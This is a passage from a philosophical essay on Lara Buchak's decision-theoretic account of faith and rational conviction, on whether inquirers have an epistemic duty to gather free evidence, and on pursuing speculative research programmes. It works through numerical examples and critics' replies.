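The 2017 paper also considers what happens over time as new evidence about Andy arrives. A colleague makes a remark, Andy looks nervous when he denies the charge, and Mary's credence goes up and down. If she always acts on her latest credence, she will probably leave him at some point when the evidence looks bad, even if he is innocent. To have a good chance of completing a worthwhile long project, she has to give weight to her earlier commitment.

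People who maximise expected utility can accept much of this. A partnership that Mary might leave at any moment is worth less than a steady one, and she can include that loss when she decides whether to leave. She can do this without giving her earlier point of view any authority of its own. The long-run argument makes a clearer case for the value of commitments than for the claim that neither point of view is privileged.

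Another objection is that someone who acts against her own credences lacks integrity. Buchak distinguishes integrity at a time, when a person's actions fit her present credences, from integrity over time, when her actions fit together into a single course. A person who takes on a long, risky project can't always have both, and Buchak regards either choice as permissible. The conflict is often temporary. Early in an inquiry, one finding can easily change a person's mind, and she has good reason to let it. Later, her evidence is solid but not overwhelming, and this is when faith affects what she does. Eventually, if the claim is true, she may have so much evidence that no likely finding would make her want to stop.

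Because Mary can foresee being tempted to leave, she may want to make it harder to leave. Buchak thinks this explains why couples make public vows after a period of getting to know each other, and why religious orders have candidates spend time in discernment before committing themselves. But if Mary finds conclusive evidence that Andy committed the fraud, she should end the partnership.

### Belief as a risk

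The argument so far has concerned commitment to an act. In *A Faithful Response to Disagreement* (2021), Buchak extends it to all-or-nothing belief, though credences must still follow the evidence.

Buchak borrows a framework from the philosopher Isaac Levi in which believing a claim has a payoff, just as an act does. A true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0. Suspending judgment is worth a middle amount, M, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1. It is worth something because the agnostic avoids error, but less than a true belief because "it will rain or it won't" conveys no information. For someone whose credence in a claim is *c*, believing it has an expected value of

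*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = *c*.

So she should believe the claim if her credence is above M. If M is 0.75, a true belief is better than agnosticism by 0.25 and a false one is worse by 0.75. In James's terms, this gives avoiding error three times as much weight as discovering truth. Buchak uses the framework to evaluate beliefs, including those that arise automatically, and doesn't assume that people choose what they believe.

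Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 in some claim and therefore believes it. She will soon receive evidence that will either raise her credence to about 0.94 or lower it to 0.5. Without a commitment, she would suspend judgment at 0.5. She can leave her belief open to revision or commit now to keeping it. Buchak calls a belief that someone is committed to keeping despite some counter-evidence a *conviction*.

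Buchak thinks that a conviction can be worth more than an ordinary belief if the claim is true, for instance because:

- Believing a truth without interruption may be better than believing it on and off. If a spouse is trustworthy, it is better never to waver about it.
- A settled belief saves intellectual effort, which Buchak calls the benefit of *confident evaluation*. Someone committed to consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, can work out how to do the most good and stop following debates about rival theories.
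- Some projects take years. A nun will find her life easier if she can rely on still believing next year.

Let *b* be the value that commitment adds if the claim is true. The table shows Buchak's example with M at 0.75.

| Evidence and truth | Probability | Commit to the belief | Believe, but revise if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, and the claim is true | 0.85 | 1 + *b* | 1 |
| Unfavourable, but the claim is true | 0.05 | 1 + *b* | 0.75 |
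| Favourable, but the claim is false | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, and the claim is false | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 |

Keeping the belief open to revision is worth 0.85 + 0.0375 + 0.0375 = 0.925. Committing is worth 0.9 × (1 + *b*). If *b* is 0, committing is worth 0.9, so she should not commit. If *b* is 0.6, committing is worth 1.44, so she should commit.

In general, call her present credence *p*, the probability of unfavourable evidence *q*, and the credence it would leave her with *c*. Committing is then better than staying open by

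*q* × (*c* − M) + *p* × *b*.

The first part of the formula is never positive, because evidence that would make suspending judgment the right response must leave her credence no higher than M. So without a bonus, committing can't be better, whatever the probabilities, as one would expect from Good's theorem. In the example the formula gives 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.75) + 0.9*b*, or 0.9*b* − 0.025, so a bonus above about 0.03 is enough to justify the commitment.

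In 2017 Buchak reached a similar result without a bonus by assuming that the believer was risk-averse, as Mary is. The 2021 version assumes only expected utility, so people can accept it even if they reject Buchak's theory of risk.

### Keeping a belief after the evidence has turned

Suppose the woman commits and the unfavourable evidence then lowers her credence to 0.5. With *b* at 0.6, keeping the belief is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, while suspending judgment is worth 0.75. She should keep the belief, although she wouldn't adopt it as an ordinary belief at that credence.

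Giving up a conviction may also cost something, *d*, whether or not the claim is true. A committed Democrat who has ignored libertarian writers for years will have a lot to learn if he changes his mind. If the believer's credence is now *c*, keeping the belief is worth *c* × (1 + *b*) and giving it up is worth M − *d*. She should keep it if

*c* × (1 + *b*) > M − *d*, which means *c* > (M − *d*) / (1 + *b*).

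Here are some results with M at 0.75:

| Bonus *b* | Cost of backing out *d* | Lowest credence for keeping the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.47 |

The first row is the rule for ordinary belief. The commitment lowers the credence she needs to go on believing, but it isn't evidence for the claim and doesn't affect her credence.

At a credence of 0.5 with no cost of backing out, she should keep the belief only if the bonus *b* is above 0.5. Yet a bonus of 0.03 was enough to make committing worthwhile. Between those values she has Mary's problem, even though she is not risk-averse. If *b* is 0.2, her best plan at the start is to commit and hold firm, which is worth 1.08. But once the evidence turns against her, keeping the belief is worth 0.6 and dropping it is worth 0.75. If she foresees that she will drop it, she can't count on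 the bonus. Buchak's solution is the cost of backing out, *d*. Any *d* above 0.15 would keep her to her commitment. If *d* is 0.2, for example, dropping the belief is worth only 0.55. She therefore gains from a penalty for changing her mind, as a couple may gain from making vows.

A conviction can survive evidence that would otherwise have led her to believe the opposite. In one of Buchak's examples, the unfavourable evidence lowers her credence to 0.2, the bonus is 0.6 and backing out costs 0.5. Keeping the belief is worth 0.32 and switching to its denial is worth 0.3, so she should go on believing something she thinks is four times as likely to be false as true. Buchak notes that this happens only when the cost of backing out is very high. It is hard to see why someone that doubtful should still count as believing the claim rather than going along with it.

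The size of the bonus, *b*, is also a difficulty. If backing out carries no penalty, *b* has to be more than 0.5, which is over twice the 0.25 by which a true belief is better than agnosticism. Buchak has no method for measuring *b* beyond comparing it with that advantage. Perhaps *b* can be that large for a claim that underlies a person's whole career or way of life, but it can't be for most claims.

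Such a large bonus also justifies too much, as Buchak partly acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose a newcomer has a credence of 0.5 and no commitments. If *b* is 0.6, committing to the claim is worth 0.8 to her, and so is committing to its denial, while suspending judgment is worth 0.75. So she should toss a coin and commit to one or the other. The woman who already believes the claim would also have as much reason to adopt the opposite conviction as to keep her own, if the new one would earn the same bonus.

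That doesn't happen in the example with *b* and *d* both at 0.2. The newcomer should suspend judgment, which is worth 0.75 to her, whereas committing is worth 0.6. The committed believer should keep her belief, because suspending judgment is worth only 0.55 to her. They differ because of the penalty for backing out, so the bonus alone doesn't explain why someone's history should affect what she believes now.

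### Disagreement and traditions

Buchak designed the model to address a puzzle about disagreement. Equally intelligent and well-informed people often disagree about religion, morality and politics. Discovering this seems to be a good reason to reconsider one's opinion, yet it also seems that people should be able to keep their opinions on the most important questions. These three claims conflict only if what a person should believe now depends entirely on her current evidence. Buchak rejects that assumption. When an equal disagrees with her, a person should change her credence, perhaps drastically, but she may still keep her conviction.

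Buchak, in *Faith and Traditions*, uses the same model to explain how people adhere to traditions and break with them. A tradition here is any body of thought or practice organised around core assumptions that its members no longer feel a need to defend. Examples include Christianity, atheism, a moral theory, and astronomy in the centuries when astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Three things about the members of traditions can look irrational:

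- They resist anomalies. Astronomers who saw planets in the wrong places made their Earth-centred models more complicated before anyone gave up the idea.
- Members of different traditions can share all their evidence and still believe opposite things.
- When people leave a tradition, the change is often sudden, like a religious conversion.

Some philosophers explain all this by saying that traditions are *incommensurable*, meaning that their members use such different concepts that they can't fully understand one another. Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known version in his work on scientific revolutions. Buchak points out that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate seem to understand each other's claims well enough, but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Buchak doesn't claim to refute Kuhn, but thinks rational convictions can explain all three features whether or not traditions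 are incommensurable.

On Buchak's account, people can reasonably begin with a high credence in their tradition's core claims. Many thoughtful people have worked on the tradition and tested its ideas, and a person may not yet have met a serious alternative. An anomaly usually lowers her credence only to a middling value, because it is seldom conclusive and someone may still explain it. Commitment is especially valuable at middling credence, since keeping track of what follows from several rival traditions at once takes a lot of work. So resisting some anomalies is rational, and in Buchak's view required. The believer feels a tension because she knows that she wouldn't accept the claim if she were starting afresh.

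The same account can explain why people who share their evidence hold opposite beliefs. A theist starts with evidence that warrants a credence of 0.9 that God exists, and an atheist starts with evidence that warrants 0.1. Each commits to their belief. They then meet, share all their evidence and agree that together it warrants a credence of exactly 0.5. If *b* and *d* are both 0.2, each needs a credence of only about 0.46 in their own belief to keep it. So the theist rationally continues to believe that God exists, and the atheist rationally continues to believe that God does not.

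Conversions seem sudden because credence can change gradually while a conviction doesn't. Suppose the theist's credence declines slowly from 0.9. An ordinary believer would suspend judgment at 0.75, but the theist keeps her belief until her credence falls below 0.46. A small piece of evidence then ends a belief that withstood much larger ones. Once she has dropped the commitment, she sees that the evidence had long been too weak to justify belief without it. Other conversions are sudden simply because the evidence changes suddenly, as it did for Saint Paul on the road to Damascus.

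With those numbers, however, the model explains losing a faith better than converting to another. At a credence of 0.45, the theist should become an agnostic, not an atheist. A direct conversion needs a bigger bonus. Suppose *b* is 0.6, *d* is 0.2 and a new commitment would earn the same bonus as the old one. At a credence of 0.43, keeping her faith is worth 0.69 to her, suspending judgment 0.55 and becoming a committed atheist 0.71, so she should convert directly. But with a bonus that large, the undecided newcomer should again toss a coin.

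A believer who faces many rival traditions is in a harder position. If a theist and an atheist regard each other as equals, each can end up with 0.5 confidence that God exists. If the members of five incompatible religions do the same and divide their confidence evenly, each religion gets 0.2. Nobody could then keep their faith unless the bonus or the penalty for backing out were very large.

This account shows that rational people *could* behave as members of traditions do. It isn't evidence that actual members are rational, because stubbornness and fear of losing friends would also make people resist anomalies and then leave abruptly. One difference is that Buchak's believer concedes how bad the evidence looks. Her theist will say that God's existence is no more likely than not, and will bet accordingly. Many religious and political believers would never say that, and the model doesn't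 justify their beliefs.

Buchak gave a public lecture, *Faith, Commitment, and Belief*, at Harvard University in February 2026. *Uncertain Faith Comes to Harvard*, a student's report of the lecture in the Harvard Salient, suggests that her theory can explain why conservatives defer to tradition. It can, but it applies equally to a committed revolutionary, because it protects whichever conviction a person already has.

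### Whether the benefits are the right kind

Evidentialists will object that the benefits of commitment are not epistemic, so Buchak seems to be defending a form of wishful thinking, in which people keep a belief because it is good for them to have it. Buchak replies that the bonus arises only if the belief is true, and because the person represents the world correctly. Believing that one will survive an illness is comforting whether or not one will, but a consequentialist saves herself wasted effort only if consequentialism is true. Anyone who still thinks that benefits such as confident action are too practical can ignore them, because Buchak holds that the benefits of confident evaluation are epistemic and enough to explain how traditions work.

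This answers the charge of wishful thinking, at least for the bonus. But the reward in Pascal's wager also depends on the belief being true, since believers enjoy eternal bliss only if God exists. Buchak acknowledges the resemblance but stresses that Pascal's reward is infinite and entirely practical, and is meant to persuade people almost regardless of their evidence. Her bonus justifies a conviction only if the believer's credence was high to begin with and has not fallen too far. It also concerns keeping a belief over time, while Pascal was concerned with having one.

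However, the reply doesn't cover *d*, the effort of backing out. The Democrat who gives up his conviction has to read the libertarians whether or not he was right, so *d* doesn't depend on the truth of the belief. Yet in the example with *b* and *d* both at 0.2, *d* keeps the believer from suspending judgment. In that respect it resembles the threat from the demon who demanded belief in a false sum, though it is much milder and arises from the work of thinking. An evidentialist can say that *d* is a reason to put off reconsidering the question, not to believe the claim.

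Shah could make a similar point about the bonus. If consequentialism is true, a commitment to it saves effort, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Someone asking whether to believe it can't use that benefit as a premise. Buchak calls such benefits "quasi-epistemic" and requires that they could either move a person to believe directly or result from some psychological mechanism that could. A natural reluctance to change one's mind might be such a mechanism. Buchak would then be claiming that this reluctance is rational for certain beliefs, not that people should reason from the benefits to the belief. Evidentialists who think a belief's rationality depends on its basis will still want to know what the conviction is based on after the evidence has turned against it.

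Confident evaluation also makes it harder to know when to stop. Buchak says that a committed consequentialist should keep track of her credence so that she can drop the theory if the evidence against it becomes too strong. But she saves effort by ignoring the theory's critics, so her credence depends mostly on evidence from people who agree with her, and it may stay high for that reason. She could correct for this by giving friendly sources less weight, but to do it well she would have to know what the critics are saying.

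### Other accounts of faith, and an exchange with a critic

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, argue that Buchak's definition excludes some cases of faith. They agree that faith is active and resilient, but think it can withstand challenges other than contrary evidence. In C. S. Lewis's novel *The Screwtape Letters*, a new Christian goes through a period when his religious duties have lost all appeal. He has learned nothing new that counts against Christianity, but he still needs faith to carry on.

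They also doubt that faith requires uncertainty. Buchak observed that we stop saying "I have faith that you passed" once a friend shows us her A. They explain this as a matter of conversation, since saying it would misleadingly suggest that we know less than we do. In their view, we should be able to put our faith in a friend even if we are certain that she deserves it.

Their most important disagreement with Buchak is about the envelope. They think that a husband can have faith in his wife and still be willing to look inside, and to let what he finds affect whether he stays. He might even open it expecting to see his faith vindicated. Buchak could reply that by making his decision depend on what is inside, he loses the protection against misleading evidence that makes faith valuable. Both sides think that conclusive evidence should end a commitment, but they disagree about whether a person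 with faith may look for it.

On the account they prefer, a person who has faith in a claim cares positively about it and has some positive cognitive attitude towards it, which may fall short of belief. As a result, she is disposed to rely on its truth and is resilient when evidence or anything else makes this difficult. She doesn't have to refuse evidence or assign the claim a probability. If they are right, Buchak's argument for declining free evidence defends only one strict kind of faith. Her argument about convictions is less affected because it concerns resilience, which both accounts require. Buchak says in the 2021 paper that this argument does not depend on having described faith correctly.

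The biologist Jerry Coyne raised a more basic objection, that no one has good enough evidence for religion. Coyne had criticised the 2012 paper on his blog, and Coyne (2013), *Lara Buchak replies*, contains Buchak's full emailed reply and Coyne's response. Buchak wrote that Coyne had misread the paper as holding religious faith to a lower standard than faith in a friend. Buchak holds both to the same standard, under which nobody should have faith without a sufficiently high credence, which must come from the evidence. Buchak thinks some people have such evidence for God's existence and others don't. Buchak added that the disadvantage of waiting applies to religious actions, and that the benefits of a Christian life come mainly on earth.

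Coyne asked what this evidence was and why it should differ from person to person, when scientific evidence is available to everyone. He also asked how it could be rational for a Muslim to have faith in the Qur'an and for a Christian to have faith in the Bible. On Buchak's theory, both could be rational if they began with different evidence. But a Muslim and a Christian who regard each other as equals and share what they know will both become less confident. They can then rationally keep their convictions, on her theory, only if their credences don't fall too far.

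Coyne's demand for evidence is harder to answer, and Buchak's theory does not answer it. She takes a person's credence as given and works out when that person may commit to a claim and keep to it. If Coyne is right that the evidence for religion is as thin as the evidence for alien abductions, a person whose credence followed the evidence would not have a high enough credence to commit to religion in the first place. Buchak and Coyne disagree about how strong the evidence for God is, but both think religious faith would be irrational without strong evidence.

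## Is there an epistemic duty to gather evidence?

Someone who accepts Buchak's account of Mary's choice could still hold that refusing free evidence is always bad inquiry. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can also be epistemically commendable.

### Scoring a credence

This argument requires a measure of how good a credence is, apart from its usefulness. Many philosophers use accuracy, which is closeness to the truth. The most popular measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared distances of a person's credences from the truth. With a minus sign in front, higher scores are better and a perfect score is 0.

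Pettigrew gives an example in which someone has a credence of 0.1 that it is sunny, 0.4 that it is windy and 0.5 that it is rainy. In fact it is sunny. Her distances from the truth are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so her score is

−(0.81 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 3 = −0.407.

She then learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. Her credences become 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and her score falls to −0.427. The evidence was true, but it made her less accurate because it raised her credence in wind so much.

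Before she heard the news, though, she should have expected it to help. Her expected score was −0.193 if she didn't find out whether it was raining, and −0.053 if she did. In 1997 Graham Oddie proved a version of Good's theorem for accuracy. If a person updates by conditionalization, learning the answer to a question never lowers her expected accuracy, and raises it if the answer might change her credences.

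Oddie's proof doesn't work for every measure. If we used plain distances instead of squared ones, someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect to be 0.48 away from the truth, but only 0.4 away if she became certain. She would then have a reason to become certain without any new evidence. With squared distances, she expects to score −0.24 if she keeps her credence and −0.4 if she becomes certain. Philosophers call a measure *strictly proper* if a person always expects her own credence to score better than any other particular credence.

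If inquirers ought to do whatever has the highest expected accuracy, they have an epistemic duty to take free evidence that bears on their question. But Buchak denies that rational people must judge their options by simple averages, and her view might apply to accuracy as well.

### Caution about the truth

Campbell-Moore and Salow's argument has five premises:

1. People have an epistemic duty to pursue what is epistemically valuable.
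2. For someone who is rationally risk-avoidant, this means choosing the act with the highest risk-weighted expected epistemic value.
3. The epistemic value of an act of inquiry is the accuracy of the credences it leads to.
4. The right measure of accuracy for her is one by which she rates her own credence above any other.
5. She expects to update by conditionalization.

They conclude that she sometimes ought, as an inquirer, to refuse free evidence.

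The fourth premise is there because the Brier score doesn't suit risk-avoidant people. Someone with Mary's risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*², and a credence of 0.65 in a claim will score −0.1225 if it is true and −0.4225 if it is false. That prospect is worth −0.296 to her. A credence of 0.5 would score −0.25 either way, so by her own standards she should drop to 0.5 just because it is safer. Campbell-Moore and Salow offer an adjusted score that divides the squared distance between the credence and the truth value by the credence or by 1 minus the credence, whichever is larger. On this score, a credence of 0.65 is worth −0.455 to her and a credence of 0.5 is worth −0.5, so she has no reason to move to 0.5.

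Now suppose she can look at evidence that is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. The table shows her adjusted score in each case.

| Evidence and truth | Probability | Don't look | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, but the claim is false | 0.15 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| Unfavourable, and the claim is false | 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Unfavourable, but the claim is true | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
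| Favourable, and the claim is true | 0.35 | −0.19 | −0.13 |

Not looking is worth −0.455, as before. Looking is worth

−0.70 + 0.85² × 0.10 + 0.65² × 0.333 + 0.35² × 0.138 = −0.47.

So she should not look. Looking might make her more confident of something false, which makes her worst outcome worse, and she gives that possibility extra weight. A risk-neutral colleague who uses the Brier score should look, because she expects a score of −0.225 if she looks and −0.2275 if she doesn't.

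The proof covers every accuracy measure that meets some modest conditions, and there are such cases for nearly any risk-avoidant attitude. These cases all involve fairly weak evidence. If the evidence would move her credence to 0.9 or 0.4, looking would be worth −0.39 and she ought to look. Very weak evidence is harmless in practical decisions because it doesn't change what anyone does, but any relevant evidence changes a person's credence, so even the weakest evidence can be worth refusing on epistemic grounds.

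The investigators' verdict on Andy is weak in this way. By the adjusted score, hearing it is worth about −0.1815 to Mary, slightly less than the −0.18 for not hearing it. By the Brier score, she had a small epistemic reason to wait for the verdict, which conflicted with her practical reason not to. If Campbell-Moore and Salow are right, that conflict disappears, and she should ignore the verdict on both epistemic and practical grounds.

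### What Buchak's defender can reject

Buchak can accept this conclusion. The 2010 paper criticised an argument *for* an epistemic duty to gather evidence, and the criticism holds even if there is no such duty. The conclusion is a problem for people who like Buchak's theory of risk but want to keep the duty. They can't keep it by denying the first premise on the grounds that epistemic norms apply only to beliefs, because that would also rule out the duty.

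The second premise is more open to challenge. Campbell-Moore and Salow give two reasons to accept it. On Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is part of how she pursues her goals, not one of the goals, so it should still apply when her goal is the truth. They also argue that the practical and epistemic standards should agree for someone who cares only about the truth.

A defender of the duty can answer that epistemic standards are supposed to be the same for everyone. If the second premise is true, two people with the same evidence and the same question can have different duties as inquirers because one of them is more cautious. Campbell-Moore and Salow consider a view that avoids this by judging everyone by every reasonable attitude to risk. On that view, gathering evidence would always be permissible, since risk neutrality is surely reasonable, but it still wouldn't be a duty in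 cases like the one in the table.

They point out that rejecting the second premise alone isn't enough. If the woman in the example averages her adjusted scores in the ordinary way, she gets −0.35 whether she looks or not, so she has no duty to look. A defender also has to reject the fourth premise. There is some reason to do so, because Buchak's theory is attractive partly for separating people's attitudes to risk from their values, but here the attitude to risk determines how much a given distance from the truth matters.

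The best reply is that people may be cautious about money, health and business partners, but must be risk-neutral about accuracy. Oddie's theorem then restores the duty to gather evidence. The drawback is that someone who cared only about the truth could have a practical reason to refuse evidence that she ought, as an inquirer, to accept. This is not a large drawback, because Buchak already allows practical and epistemic standards to conflict, but a defender would still have to explain why accuracy should be treated differently from other goods.

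### Doubting how one will react

People who maximise expected utility can have good reason to refuse free evidence if they aren't certain that they will update by conditionalization. Good assumed this certainty, but Neth drops the assumption in *Rational Aversion to Information*.

In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A small bet wins or loses $1. A big bet wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet. At present she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so she can't expect to do better than $0. If she sees the first toss land heads, she ought to raise her credence in heads on the second toss to 2/3. A small bet on heads would then be worth a third of a dollar, while a big one would lose $2 on average. But she thinks there is some chance, ε, that she will overreact and become 90% confident of heads. The two bets then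 look equally good to her, and Neth has her take the big one. Watching the first toss is therefore worth

(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2,

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. In that case she should make her choice without watching.

The argument requires only that Ann isn't sure she will update perfectly, even if she in fact will. Neth argues that a rational person shouldn't be sure. How Ann will react is an empirical matter, and psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence of this kind. If she were completely certain of her future rationality, she would have to remain certain even after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs reasoning.

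Neth's calculation is about money, but Ann's doubt that she will update correctly also affects her expected accuracy. By the Brier score, she expects −0.25 if she doesn't watch, −0.222 if she watches and updates correctly, and −0.277 if she watches and overreacts. So for the sake of accuracy she should watch unless she thinks she is more likely than not to overreact. If she puts the chance of overreacting at 30%, she should watch if she cares only about accuracy, but not if she cares only about money. The two standards can therefore conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, even without Buchak's theory of risk.

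Neth mentions teachers who mark essays without seeing the students' names. A teacher who knows that George got an A last time may give that fact too much weight, so she can expect to grade more accurately if she doesn't know whose essay she is marking. The duty that Campbell-Moore and Salow discuss applies only to people who are certain that they will process the evidence rationally, so this case isn't a counterexample, but it does suggest that few people are ever in that position.

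### Judging beliefs by their results, and judging acts

The arguments so far have judged acts of inquiry by how accurate they make people. Judging beliefs the same way has strange results. Suppose your evidence weakly supports a claim and warrants a credence of 0.6. Someone powerful guarantees that you will later learn for certain whether the claim is true, but only if you disregard your evidence now and adopt a credence of 0.5. Your expected Brier score would fall only slightly now, from −0.24 to −0.25, and later you would have a perfect score of 0 instead of −0.24. If rational beliefs were the ones that promote accuracy, you ought to accept.

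Most people think that a credence of 0.5 would still be irrational. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Hilary Greaves and Selim Berker argued in 2013 that theories which judge beliefs by their epistemic consequences can't avoid giving the wrong answer in this case, though other philosophers are more hopeful. Evidentialists can readily explain the irrationality by saying that the offer is a bribe, and that a bribe of knowledge is no more evidence for the claim than a bribe of cash.

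A laboratory with a single sample might face a similar choice. A quick test would give weak evidence now but destroy the sample, ruling out a conclusive analysis later. Skipping the test seems responsible rather than irrational, even though it also gives up a little accuracy now for much more later. Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that it is normal to consider later accuracy when deciding what evidence to gather, even if it is odd to do so when deciding what to believe. Pettigrew similarly compares a long inquiry to a series of dental procedures, some of which make things worse before the last one makes them better.

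The laboratory case is a good reason to judge inquiry by its results, but it gives little support to refusing evidence in cases like Mary's, because the scientists give up weak evidence to get strong evidence. Mary would gain only a smaller risk of being misled.

### Counting windows

Other philosophers doubt that a failure to gather evidence is ever an epistemic failing. Kelly (2003) held that reasons to gather evidence or run experiments are instrumental, but that what it is rational to believe once the results are in is not. So the filmgoer in his paper has no duty to find out how the film ends. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, quote Stewart Cohen's blunter view that to require people to seek more evidence "is to conflate rationality with curiosity". If this is right, Mary has no epistemic duty to wait for the verdict, whatever her attitude to risk.

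Jane Friedman's window counter, who loses count if she also forms every belief her evidence supports, was designed to put pressure on this division. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, has her standing outside Grand Central Station, trying to find out how many windows the Chrysler Building has. ("Zetetic" means related to inquiry.) The conflict arises as follows:

1. Someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it.
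2. The counter can't finish her count unless she ignores most of what is going on around her for an hour.
3. So she may not spend that hour forming beliefs about the passers-by.
4. Anyone with excellent evidence for a claim may believe it.
5. She has excellent evidence for a great many claims about the passers-by, so she may form those beliefs.

McGrath's reply, that evidence justifies a belief without obliging anyone to form it, doesn't remove this conflict, since the fourth step only *permits* belief. Kelly could say that the first principle is practical and the fourth epistemic. Friedman finds that division unprincipled because she sees no reason for epistemologists to care what people do with information that happens to reach them, but not how they get the information they need. If the first principle is epistemic, people with a question to answer can have epistemic duties to gather some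 evidence and to ignore the rest.

Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, says that Friedman would probably respond by revising the traditional principles about belief, but he thinks this is unnecessary. Whether someone inquired well is a separate question from whether her resulting belief is rational. Similarly, how well someone decides is separate from whether she forms the right intention. A woman who tosses a coin to decide whether to save a drowning child, and saves him because it lands heads, has decided badly but formed the right intention. A lifeguard who swims to the nearest of a dozen people in trouble may have decided sensibly, given how little time she had, even if a longer look would have shown that someone else needed her more.

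In one of Thorstad's cases, Sherlock Holmes watches a bird through the window while a witness is talking. He inquires badly, but his beliefs about the bird may be perfectly rational. In the other, the head of a laboratory avoids evidence that her staff dislike her, because learning this would discourage her so much that she would make fewer discoveries. Her belief that they love her is irrational, but avoiding the evidence may be a rational way to learn more overall. Thorstad adds that this is less clear once we count the further false beliefs that her mistake might lead to.

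Thorstad's distinction removes the contradiction, because the counter's beliefs about the passers-by would be rational even though forming them would be bad inquiry. Mary's credence of 0.9 can also be exactly right even if she should have waited. But the distinction doesn't settle whether waiting would be an *epistemic* duty. Thorstad counts a norm of inquiry as epistemic if it rests on the value of things like true belief and knowledge, and thinks some norms qualify. Friedman's first principle qualifies only in part, since it also depends on what a person wants to know.

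### Losing trust in careless inquirers

Flores and Woodard argue for the duty from the way people criticise one another. If we have a legitimate practice of criticising people epistemically for how they do something, we have reason to think that epistemic norms apply to it. We have such a practice for how people gather evidence, so we have reason to think that epistemic norms apply to gathering evidence.

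On their account, a distinctive sign of epistemic criticism is that we trust the person less as a source of information. By contrast, you may blame a friend for lying to you without thinking she is bad at forming beliefs. Their example is Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from one website that promotes fad diets. She believes its advice to put coconut oil in coffee and sees no need to check. The advice happens to have good scientific support, but we would still trust Claire less about nutrition and encourage her to read more widely.

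An evidentialist could say that Claire is mishandling evidence she already has, namely that other sources exist. Flores and Woodard reply that someone who has spent years among like-minded sources may lack even that evidence, and we would still criticise them. They also don't think the criticism is really moral or practical. A gossip who pries into other people's lives may be morally at fault and still be an excellent source on who is getting divorced.

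They also deny that responding to evidence and gathering it are very different. Working out what follows from what one already knows can take more effort than typing a question into a search engine. If norms on gathering evidence seem too demanding, they may still be duties that allow some choice about when and how to fulfil them, and that other duties often override.

Their examples support a narrower duty than the one Oddie's theorem suggests. Claire could satisfy her critics either by reading more or by giving up her opinion about coconut oil. Nobody criticises people who have no view on the subject for failing to look into it. Flores and Woodard suggest something similar when they say that a person may acquire duties to gather evidence by taking a stance on a question. Mary has taken a stance on whether Andy is honest, so such a duty could apply to her.

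A duty based on expected accuracy also has trouble with people whose past neglect has made them confident. Pettigrew describes Jim, who wants only the truth about climate change. For years he failed to gather easily available evidence that humans cause it, although by his credences at the time he should have. He is now so sure the causes are natural that he thinks new evidence is very unlikely to change his mind and not worth even a small cost. By his present credences, he is right not to bother. Pettigrew suggests judging him instead by the credences he would have had if he had inquired as he should.

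### What would settle the dispute

Suppose a woman is curious about an old murder. Nothing practical depends on the answer, and she is certain that she would update correctly. A free clue would move her credence that the butler did it from 0.65 to either 0.7 or 0.6, but she declines to look at it because she dislikes the chance of becoming more confident of something false. She is inquiring badly if Oddie's theorem is the right guide, but well if Campbell-Moore and Salow's premises are true. Kelly could say that any mistake she makes is about how to get what she wants.

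Our practice of trusting and distrusting people won't help much here, because the clue would improve her Brier score by only 0.0025 on average, and nobody would notice the difference in her reliability. The careless inquirers we distrust usually miss much stronger evidence.

It is better to ask how much an inquirer is permitted to fear being wrong. William James thought that temperament, not evidence, decides whether a person fears believing a falsehood more than missing a truth. If he was right, it is hard to see why a cautious temperament may affect what a person believes but not which evidence she looks at. That would favour the second of Campbell-Moore and Salow's premises. To defend a duty to gather evidence, a defender of Buchak would need to argue that caution about error is a bias inquirers should correct, even though caution about money is not.

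## Believing a speculative research programme and working on it

Unlike people in the disputes about free evidence, who could look at the evidence if they chose to, researchers in some sciences won't have decisive evidence for decades and must choose what to work on without it. Many join a *research programme*, a long-running line of research built on a core claim that its members take for granted. Few people deny that a promising programme deserves some work, but there is disagreement about whether its promise is also a reason to think that its core claim is true.

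If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory would get the work it needs to become well supported. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) treats this "problem of innovation" as a challenge to the idea that science is rational, since progress seems to require some scientists to go against the evidence. Fischer takes an example from Eli Lichtenstein. When Copernicus began to argue that the Earth moves, he had no finished system to compare with Ptolemy's. He judged that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that a more basic change might work better. That judgment could have been reasonable even if the evidence favoured Ptolemy.

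### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote Peter Achinstein's later account of pursuit. Someone pursuing a hypothesis states it precisely, draws out its consequences, applies it to new areas and tests it. She need not believe it, or even think it probable. Physicists, for example, study the Ising model of magnetism although they know it grossly distorts real magnets.

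Pursuing a theory differs from accepting it in more than the amount of evidence required, according to *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025). Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, lists some reasons for pursuing a theory, such as that it is testable, suggests new experiments, or comes with a useful analogy. None of these has to be evidence for the theory. Many testable claims are false, and a well-confirmed theory may leave no interesting work to do.

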